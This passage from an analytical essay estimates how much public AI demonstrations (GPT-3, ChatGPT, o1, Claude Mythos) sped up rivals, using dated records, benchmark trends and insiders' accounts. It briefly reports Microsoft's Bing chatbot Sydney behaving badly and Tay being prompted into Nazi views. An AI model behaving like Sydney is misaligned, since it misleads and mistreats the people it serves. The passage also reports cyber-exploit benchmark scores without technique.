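Only the last interval measures how long DeepMind took to match GPT-3 after the model was publicly announced. Outsiders would not know this interval if DeepMind had not included the training dates in its paper.

Naver's HyperClova, the first public match for GPT-3, came a year after it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI took 92 days from starting its project to having a trained model, and that Meta took 78. A year is far longer than either, so the minimum build time test can't show that Naver, or anyone else, began before the GPT-3 announcement. Cottier also took the long wait as a sign that rivals probably began after the announcement. That may be true of Naver, which brought in a new supercomputer in October 2020. But Gopher is a counterexample, because DeepMind started it before the GPT-3 paper and still published later than Naver.

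The delays also weaken his case against independent discovery. He put the chance that some laboratory had a similar model almost ready in May 2020, and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator, below 50%. He reasoned that such a laboratory would have added something new and published within six months, and none did. But Gopher shows that a finished model can go unpublished for a year.

Even the date of the demonstration is debatable. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid attention and skipped its usual blog post. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. In mid-July 2020, people with early access began posting examples on Twitter, and those of GPT-3 writing working software drew the most attention. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July. The paper could have convinced a specialist in May, but a manager who needed to see GPT-3 work might not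 have been convinced until July, only five months before Gopher was finished.

Cottier ranked this publicity as the most important factor that sped up GPT-3's followers, ahead of donated computing and free software, but he was very uncertain whether it had influenced any particular leading laboratory. The locations of the searches hint at a link. Several of the early followers were Chinese or Korean, and interest as a share of all searches was highest in China and second highest in South Korea, with the United States 17th. However, Google's search engine is blocked in China, so the Chinese figure comes from an unusual group of people.

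Cottier quotes only three people on how GPT-3 affected other laboratories, and none of them claimed to know when DeepMind or Google would have built such a model without it. He also uses the unnamed researcher's "about a year" twice, as a fifth of the 11-month estimate and as support for the final six months, although he says he gave it little weight. I would treat six months as an informed guess, good enough to make both zero and two years unlikely for DeepMind, but less reliable for Google.

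### The same reasoning applied to Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Epoch, by then called Epoch AI, used a trend in much the same way to judge Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

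The index measures what models can do, which is closer to what might surprise a rival than Cottier's compute figures were. It mostly covers exploitation, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos was equally far ahead at *finding* flaws. Companies that used Mythos reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and heavier spending would have turned up more flaws with older models too. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, rivals partly learned from the announcement what their existing models could already do.

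The figure of "seven months ahead" also depends on the trend line used, as it did for GPT-3. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from a different measure, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A model that completes tasks twice as long as expected is 8 months ahead on the older estimate and 4.7 months ahead on the newer one.

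In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos fit the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger, though he thought that ability was itself effectively a break from the trend. If rivals were also about to build larger models, a trend based on smaller ones would overstate how long they needed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026. GPT-5.5, a rival model, came out 16 days later, but it had matched only an early version of Mythos. Many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the stronger April version were too easy to reveal the difference.

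A harder test, ExploitBench, did reveal it. It scores how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, which runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported in May that Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos managed to run arbitrary code on 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on two. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* gives counts of 18 and one.

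OpenAI closed that gap on 26 June, after a lag of 80 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a model that was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published two weeks later, gives scores of 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 47.9% for GPT-5.5.

Late June is a fair date for OpenAI, although other tests give other dates. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* describes a specialised OpenAI model that in June beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, by 85.6% to 83.8% on a benchmark called CyberGym, but Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached CyberGym's ceiling. By contrast, OpenAI said that when Sol was tested on the code underlying the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of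 an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, however, Sol had also beaten Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Those closed models were older than Mythos Preview.

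OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in late June 2026, more than four months before the trend would have reached that level in early November. Following Cottier's reasoning, one might attribute that whole gap to the announcement, but OpenAI was already ahead of the trend when GPT-5.5 came out. If it had merely kept a three-month lead, it would have matched Mythos Preview in early August, leaving about six weeks to attribute to the announcement. With a two-month lead, that figure would be about ten weeks.

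Even if GPT-5.5's lead really was 3 months, both figures are sensitive to how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. If it was only 3 months ahead, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, OpenAI should have matched it in April and was, if anything, slow. If it was 13 months ahead, OpenAI beat its expected date by more than 7 months.

The timing supports a small estimate. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" testing Sol's safeguards before the preview, so a version of the model must have existed by about the start of June, less than two months after the Mythos announcement on 7 April. Since pre-training alone can take that long, OpenAI probably either began work on Sol before the announcement or built it by refining an existing model. The announcement could still have changed what OpenAI trained the model to be good at, and by 5 November OpenAI had released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find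 exploitable flaws. But demand from customers who wanted to secure their software would explain that product just as well.

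## ChatGPT and the chatbots Google had not released

Google could have built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but it hadn't. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had a comparable chatbot and was keeping it from the public. Cottier's six-month estimate was about building a model, so it doesn't apply here. Company records are good evidence of what Google had in 2022, but much weaker evidence of when it would have released the chatbot. There are only guesses about whether ChatGPT brought advanced AI in general any closer, but two people explained theirs in enough detail to compare.

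### What Google and Anthropic already had

The engineer Daniel De Freitas built Google's chatbot Meena with colleagues who, Noam Shazeer later recalled, were neglecting their day jobs to help. Google demonstrated Meena in January 2020 and later renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer, who left Google to run a rival chatbot company, Character AI, said Google was reluctant to release LaMDA because large companies worry about launching something that can "say anything".

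When Google announced LaMDA in 2021, it warned that people could misuse such a model and that the model might amplify biases. In 2022 Google let the public try a limited version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. LaMDA became famous that summer because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient.

The best evidence of Google's intentions is a statement from about four weeks before ChatGPT came out. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google would not let people mass-produce text with such tools without controls, "not at this stage", as O'Brien (2023) recounts in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. He spoke before the public had reacted to ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have influenced what he said.

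Former employees give similar reasons. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, says in Alex Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that executives feared bad publicity and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had quickly prompted to express Nazi views. Mustafa Suleyman, then at Google, says that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who expected LaMDA to keep making things up and to undermine the search business. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* quotes him saying that he and others were desperate to launch it. But he left to start his own company months before ChatGPT appeared, so his account is better evidence of the resistance than of Google's plans at the end of 2022.

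Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earns money when people click on ads beside search results. Just after ChatGPT's launch, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that ads fit awkwardly into a conversation.

Anthropic also held back a chatbot, training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and choosing to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*. It began to deploy Claude only once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. ChatGPT came out months after Anthropic had finished that model, so it can't have sped up the model's development, but it probably sped up the release by narrowing the gap. Claude is still not evidence of fully independent discovery, because many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI and brought their knowledge with them.

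### Was LaMDA as good as ChatGPT?

People who had used LaMDA inside Google tended to call it the better chatbot. Lemoine predicted that if Google ever released it, LaMDA would "smoke" ChatGPT. They had worked on LaMDA or admired it, and hardly anyone outside Google could check their claims.

In one outside test, published in early February 2023 in The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*, journalists put questions to LaMDA and ChatGPT with the help of a Google engineer. LaMDA got five of ten competition maths problems right and ChatGPT three, while ChatGPT got nine of ten reading questions right and LaMDA seven, so each scored 12 out of 20. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT's maths, LaMDA still won a second round by two points, but ChatGPT tied when the journalists gave it another try. Twenty or thirty questions are too few to detect a modest difference, though they would probably have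 revealed a huge one. Google had also had two months since ChatGPT's launch to improve its chatbot, which is enough time to refine a large model but probably not to build one from scratch.

Other evidence makes LaMDA look weaker. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant that Google had built on it and found it of little use, according to O'Brien. Sloan didn't think ChatGPT came close to a human writer either. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the internal version was "a lot more toxic at a level". The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* adds that Google had not refined it enough with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred.

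Whether this means Google lacked the capability depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models until early 2021, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that RLHF contributed only modestly. He thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy for anyone to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

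Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post there. He pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". His inference that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF relied on another writer's guess. If the guess was right, a strong language model without RLHF was hard to sell, and Google's refusal to release LaMDA looks less like timidity.

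Even so, Google could obtain what it lacked. OpenAI researchers had published their first RLHF results in 2017, and Google's sister company DeepMind described its own chatbot trained with human feedback, Sparrow, in September 2022, so Habryka's claim that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with such a system was too strong. Google still had to make LaMDA fit for the public, but it didn't need OpenAI to show that this was possible.

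Google built Bard, the chatbot it eventually released, on a small, efficient version of LaMDA, which Pichai compared to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars, according to Fortune (2023). Bard's mistakes, such as its wrong answer about a space telescope in its promotional video, are therefore weak evidence of how capable the full model was. The choice of a smaller version suggests another possible gap, since a company that can run a large chatbot for its employees may not be able to run it cheaply for millions of people.

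Google already largely had the capability, since it had a model that could hold a conversation and answer questions about as well as ChatGPT. In December 2022, Google mostly learned that many people would use a chatbot despite its errors and forgive OpenAI for them. By the definition used here, that is more commercial pressure than a demonstration effect.

ChatGPT affected Google's research as well as its release decisions. DeepMind's researchers told The Economist that the company was putting more resources into language models. A Google employee told Fortune in February 2023 that Google had accelerated the timelines of its AI projects. So ChatGPT may have sped up Google's next models, even if it did not speed up the one Google already had. Measuring the effect would require the old timelines, which nobody has published.

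### When Google would have released a chatbot anyway

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and, as Verdict notes, one day before Microsoft announced its new Bing. Bard opened to a limited number of users on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Fortune put the lag at about four months.

Some reporting suggests that Google hurried its response to ChatGPT. CNBC reported that one of Google's AI teams was asked in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* describes Google reassigning whole departments in December and reportedly fast-tracking Bard, but leaves open whether Google had planned on February all along.

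Testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed Bard out in response to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). She reportedly said that Bard's error didn't justify that conclusion, because Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too. The order of the two announcements supports her, although Google could have known what Microsoft was planning. Reid added that such mistakes were why Google had been "hesitant to put it forward". This supports the view that Google had been holding back a chatbot, but it doesn't show when Google had planned to release one.

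The judge who ruled against Google in 2024 called the addition of generative AI to search engines "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality", as quoted in Mondaq's *Google Is an Illegal Monopoly, Federal Court Rules*. But he was deciding whether Google had broken the law, so he didn't have to estimate when Google would have added generative AI without that competition.

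Three people with inside knowledge have commented on whether or when Google would have released a chatbot if ChatGPT had not come out. Lemoine said that Google had planned a full release of LaMDA for the end of 2022, according to a news report on Kowatek. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too* reports. In April 2026 he said that Google would probably have shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that". Nemade, by contrast, was convinced that Google would not have released the technology without pressure from OpenAI.

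| Account | Release without ChatGPT | Time saved, counting to Bard's opening in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | end of 2022 | none, since Bard was later than that |
| Pichai, 2025 | a few months after ChatGPT's launch | about none |
| Pichai, 2026 | August 2023 | about 5 months |
| Nemade | when a rival forced Google to act | depends on the next rival |

The 2026 row is right only if Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's launch. But he had just been talking about Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA, which became public in June 2022. Nine months after that is March 2023, when Google opened Bard. If he was counting from then, he was saying that ChatGPT did not change the date. He also has a reason to present Google as nearly ready, and he was recalling events from more than three years earlier.

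Nemade's account doesn't imply that Google would have waited for years. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, and Google had again needed 111 days to respond, Bard would have opened in early July. In that case, ChatGPT brought Bard forward by about three and a half months. The same limit applies to the August date, because GPT-4 would probably have disrupted that plan too. The delay could have been much longer only if OpenAI had shown the public neither model. Anthropic might not have gone first then, since it was waiting for the public state of the art to catch up.

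A plausible range for Google's release is therefore zero to about three and a half months. Ghahramani's "not at this stage" suggests the upper half, because it doesn't sound like a company about to launch in weeks. Company records can't settle the matter, because they show what managers decided in the situations they faced, and Google's managers never faced a 2023 in which nobody had released a popular chatbot. Even a dated launch plan would show only what Google intended, and companies often miss such dates.

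### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

In January 2023 Christiano and Habryka argued about how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Both had positions to defend, since Christiano had developed the training method and Habryka had warned for two years that it would make AI more profitable.

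Habryka began by claiming that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Microsoft invested the same sum in OpenAI that January, but Habryka didn't derive his figure from it. Microsoft may well have invested without ChatGPT's release, because rumours of the talks went back to November and ChatGPT came out on November 30.

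Christiano called the claim unreasonable. If every product and decision of that kind had an effect of $10 billion, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than investment had ever varied. Habryka replied with a calculation. He guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, that this total could easily vary by half from one year to the next, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off:

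$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product to date. Christiano hadn't realised Habryka was counting so broadly, and accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2–5%.

Christiano then estimated that the resulting speed-up was 1 to 2 weeks, or less than one week if the extra money lasted only a year. He didn't show his working, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. If progress is proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for a year adds 2–5% of a year's progress, or about 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's one-year figure is lower, presumably because extra money buys less progress than average when skilled people are scarce. His final figure of 1 to 4 weeks is a guess at ChatGPT's overall effect.

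The same rule shows how much each of their assumptions matters.

| Assumption | Speed-up in weeks |
|---|---|
| $10 billion extra in one year, out of $200–500 billion | 1.0–2.6 |
| The same, but each extra dollar counts 3–5 times | 3–13 |
| GPT-4 would have attracted the same money 104 days later | 0.3–0.7 |
| GPT-4 would have done so, and each dollar counts 3–5 times | 0.9–3.7 |
| $10 billion extra, out of only $50 billion | 10 |

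Habryka chose the multiplier of 3–5 because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, whereas most AI investment goes into applications that do little to hasten it. He said the number was a guess. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically. He didn't say how small, but a 10% chance that it brought advanced AI forward by a year would add five weeks on average. The estimate would then rise from 3–13 weeks to 8–18, which is close to his answer.

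Christiano's main objection was that the surprise was coming anyway. ChatGPT revealed a gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do, and he expected GPT-4 to reveal it if nothing else did first. He suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. As the table shows, this adjustment matters about as much as Habryka's multiplier and nearly cancels it. The objection fails if excitement needs time to build, because investors who first saw a good chatbot in March would then have made each later decision late as well. Even then, each delay would be about 15 weeks, near the top of Habryka's range.

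The size of the total is just as uncertain. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated, because $50 billion at each of four technology companies would pay for more new staff than they could plausibly absorb in a year. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Against that total, $10 billion is a 20% increase, or about ten weeks under the simple rule. Using the smaller total with the full multiplier would count the same correction twice, because both are ways of leaving out investment that has little to do with general AI.

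In February, after a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. The same increase would raise the estimate in weeks to between 12 and 24. The report was good evidence about demand, but not about whether GPT-4 would have attracted the same users a few months later.

### What later spending suggests

Investment since then has been far larger than $10 billion. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google's annual capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion, most of it for AI, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's $180bn bet*. Google now spends nearly as much in a year as the low end of Habryka's guess for the whole world in 2023.

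This makes $10 billion look too small as a measure of ChatGPT's effect. If ChatGPT moved Google's whole path of spending forward by just one month, Google would have spent an extra $12.5 billion by the time it reached $180 billion a year, a twelfth of the increase in its annual spending. That large sum would still reflect a shift of only one month. At this scale the dollar figure is almost meaningless without the length of the shift, as Christiano had said.

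The timing of the growth fits his view that the money would have come anyway. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $31 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, so the large increase began more than a year after ChatGPT. By then, GPT-4, several rival models and paying customers could justify it. Pichai describes the spending as a response to demand. However, data centres take a long time to plan, and Alphabet's total also covers things other than AI, so the flat total in 2023 could hide an early shift in priorities.

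Habryka's multiplier is harder to judge. Google can use its chips to train a more capable model or to answer customers' questions, and the spending figure doesn't separate the two. Pichai also says that memory chips and the silicon wafers used to make processors are in short supply, and that more money can't quickly fix this. When supplies are fixed, a company that spends more partly takes chips from its rivals, so each extra dollar adds less to the field's progress than to the company's own.

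Habryka and Christiano both thought that new entrants might matter more than the money. Some had entered before ChatGPT. According to The Economist, generative-AI startups raised $2.7 billion in 110 deals during 2022, and Anthropic and Character AI had already built chatbots. Others entered because of ChatGPT. In early 2023, Elon Musk was approaching researchers about a new laboratory to build an alternative to it. Habryka worried that governments would find AI harder to regulate with more companies in the race and with Google and Microsoft both fully committed. Neither he nor Christiano estimated the effect of new entrants in weeks.

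## What dated records and insiders show about o1 and its rivals

No rival is publicly known to have had a finished reasoning model when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, but four companies had shown one within 130 days. Several had published parts of the method beforehand, and one of Google's technical leads has described when his team formed. The evidence on timing is therefore better than it is for GPT-3 or ChatGPT, which makes it possible to ask separately whether rivals already had the parts and why they combined them when they did.

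### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. One of its main tests was the AIME, a 15-question exam for top American high school maths students. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI didn't release until December, solved 74%.

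Rivals probably learned more from two charts than from the scores. One showed accuracy rising smoothly as OpenAI multiplied the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model reasoned for longer before answering. In the bandit model's terms, the scores raised a rival's belief p that the approach works, and the charts raised the prize V, because they suggested that further spending would keep improving results. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had wondered whether outsiders would see what the charts meant. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he was surprised by how many did.

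OpenAI did not release the training data, the details of how it rewarded the model, or the model's raw reasoning. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. Brown compared this to withholding a model's weights. But OpenAI published eight full examples of the model's reasoning, and because it charged users for the hidden text, they could tell roughly how much the model was writing.

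Outsiders had to guess the rest of how o1 worked. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, used the prices and examples to guess in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the model wrote several candidates for each step, scored them and continued from the best. He later reconsidered in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, which sets out the case that all the searching had happened during training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, relayed another guess, that OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people. A rival that read all of this would have known that OpenAI had a method that worked, but not how to reproduce it.

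### What rivals had before September 2024

Much of the groundwork for o1 was public. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In July 2024 Google announced that its mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof was trained with reinforcement learning, but it wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, so it wasn't a general reasoning model.

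In August, researchers at DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published a paper on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the finding that extra time spent answering can improve results as much as using a much larger model, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's second chart showed something similar a month later. But the August paper's methods searched among answers or revised them, and it didn't show what would happen if a developer used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length.

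DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a suitable form of reinforcement learning. It published GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in February 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model, R1. The supplement to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a paper in *Nature*, explains how it works. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer earns a reward r, which for a maths problem can simply be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

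A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers like those with a positive A more likely and answers like the others less likely. GRPO takes less computation than PPO, an older method that also trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the rewards.

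In February 2024, GRPO looked like a way to use less computing power. It raised a small model's score on competition maths by only about five percentage points, and a company would hardly have reorganised its research around GRPO for a gain that small.

The formula also shows why reinforcement learning might have begun to work at several companies around the same time. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16, while a model that solves it 20% of the time has a 97% chance. As companies' ordinary models improved, each company would therefore have reached a point where the same training suddenly started working, whether or not it had heard from the others.

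DeepSeek's researchers saw something like this. Their first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning worked once they moved to larger models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had released the 230-billion-parameter model in May 2024, so it had a training method and a suitable model four months before OpenAI announced o1. It didn't show a reasoning model until November. Either doubt or ordinary engineering could explain the wait, and DeepSeek hasn't published the dates of its experiments.

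### How quickly rivals matched it

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, may have produced the first public match when it launched K0-math, a mathematics model, on 16 November 2024. In Moonshot's own tests, reported by KrASIA (2024), K0-math reached 83% of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, and beat OpenAI's public models on Chinese school and university entrance problems. DeepSeek previewed R1 four days after the K0-math launch.

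| Model | Made public | Lag in days | AIME result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K0-math (Moonshot AI) | 16 November 2024 | 65 | 83% of o1-mini's score |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 December 2024 | 98 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |

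The models from November matched o1-preview, and the two from January matched the full o1. September is the better starting point for measuring R1's lag, because OpenAI had already published the full o1's scores by then. Counting from the full model's release on 5 December would give a lag of just 46 days.

These lags are much shorter than the year or more that GPT-3's rivals needed, mainly because nobody had to start with pre-training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, turning an existing model into R1 cost DeepSeek the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model underneath. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour and used 512 chips at a time, so the training runs would have taken about 12 days. (The figure leaves out failed experiments and salaries.)

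The low price of testing this form of training weakens the case that OpenAI's demonstration was decisive. In the bandit model, the cheaper an idea is to test, the less a lab needs to believe in it before trying. Even a sceptical lab should have been willing to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on a promising form of training, so OpenAI's news would have mattered less than it did for GPT-3, which was far more expensive to train. But Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told reporters that computing power would not be the bottleneck for a long time and that the ability to innovate would matter more. If he was right, the scarce resource was the attention of a small number of good researchers, and a company might well want to be certain an idea worked before it reassigned them.

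### A team that began because of o1

The minimum build time is easiest to estimate from a team whose starting date is certain. Qin and colleagues, several of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began because of OpenAI's announcement and recorded their work from 12 September to 8 October 2024.

They first tested o1 and read earlier research, then assembled a team. They studied OpenAI's eight published examples closely, counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often marked a change of direction. Two doctoral students in mathematics mapped how the model had reasoned through a problem.

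The team then tried four ways of producing similar text. They searched a tree of possible steps while another model scored each step, let a model choose when to backtrack, had one model criticise another's reasoning, and asked people to write down everything they thought while solving a problem, including their mistakes.

Twenty-six days after o1's announcement, the team had trained models on 327 examples of long reasoning. These models scored about 8 percentage points higher on competition maths than the same models did after training on ordinary solutions. They were still far from o1's performance, which the team had said at the outset it wasn't trying to equal. But by late November, about 74 days after the announcement, the team had beaten o1-preview on the AIME through distillation, using tens of thousands of solutions obtained from o1.

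The team started this project purely because o1 had demonstrated what was possible. Much of what the team achieved afterwards also relied on eight published examples and on distillation, which copies a model's outputs.

The diary mostly weakens the build time test for other companies. A university group spent its first month on experiments it later abandoned and still beat o1-preview on one maths exam in 74 days. A company with more people and chips could probably have done the same sooner through distillation, so Moonshot's lag of 65 days and DeepSeek's of 69 don't show that either project began before September.

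The lags do support a weaker conclusion, that the early rivals must already have had a large model and software for reinforcement learning in September. A company with neither could hardly have built both and trained a reasoning model by mid-November. This conclusion is consistent with the published record.

### When Google brought its researchers together

The fullest inside account comes from Jack Rae, who led Google DeepMind's technical work on "thinking" models. Nathan Labenz interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"* shortly after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Labenz asked why nearly every leading company had produced the same kind of model within a few months.

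Rae said Google had been relying more and more on reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of its Gemini models "for at least a year". It rewarded them for answers it could verify as correct, and it had released models trained this way before it had any thinking models. He didn't think there had been a single breakthrough. In his view, the models had improved steadily on Google's internal measurements, sometimes with almost scary predictability, until they became good enough for the public to notice.

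He then described a more abrupt change, when Google assembled groups in "September, October time" to work specifically on thinking and test-time compute. Within about a month they had results they considered breakthroughs, and in December they released an experimental thinking model based on Gemini Flash, a small and fast model.

Rae's account supports both explanations. The ingredients were largely independent of o1, because a year of reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't have been a response to an announcement made about six months before the interview. Rae said this experience gave Google a "low barrier to entry". But Google decided to put dedicated groups on the problem in the same weeks as o1. Rae didn't say that o1 had prompted the decision, but he attributed the industry's convergence partly to researchers noticing "very small bits of information" about a model improving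 in some way and then rushing into the new area. Labenz suggested that the idea had been an obvious candidate and had worked very well once people tried it. Rae agreed that this was how things had gone within Gemini, but said he couldn't speak for other companies.

A two-week difference in when Google formed the groups would change the interpretation. If it formed them in the first days of September, o1's release can't have been the reason, though rumours about the model could have been. If it formed them in October, the release is the obvious explanation. Google may also have had other reasons. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google over its reluctance to release chatbots, returned in August 2024 to help lead Gemini, and new leaders often reorganise teams.

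On 2 October 2024, 20 days after o1's launch, Bloomberg's *Google Is Working on Reasoning AI, Chasing OpenAI's Efforts* reported that several teams at Google had been making progress on similar software "in recent months", so some of this work must have begun before the announcement. The sources were anonymous, which limits the report's value, but they were describing events as they happened, whereas Rae was looking back after a success. One source also said that some people at DeepMind worried after o1 that they had fallen behind, though less than they had after ChatGPT, because Google had by then shown some reasoning work of its own.

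Together, the two accounts suggest that several separate teams were already working on reasoning and that Google then concentrated the effort. Irving described a similar pattern at DeepMind after GPT-3, where a project was already under way and the news gave it a push.

Rae's dates give another estimate of the minimum build time. The release on 19 December came 109 days after the start of September and 49 days after the end of October. So a group with a good model, plenty of chips and a year's experience needed between seven weeks and three and a half months. Every lag in the table is longer than seven weeks, so by this estimate too, any of the rivals could have decided to build a reasoning model after seeing o1.

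If o1 did prompt Google's decision, it saved Google only the time until another lab's model would have prompted the same decision. Suppose OpenAI had stayed silent and DeepSeek had still published R1 on 20 January 2025. If Google had responded to R1 in 98 days, as it did to o1, its first thinking model would have come out on 28 April 2025, 130 days later than it did. If DeepSeek's November preview had been enough to prompt a response, the delay would have been 69 days. If Google would have formed its groups that autumn anyway, o1 saved it little or no time.

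So o1 sped Google up by at most about four months, and possibly not at all. The four-month limit holds only if DeepSeek would have kept to the same dates without o1.

### DeepSeek and the charge of copying

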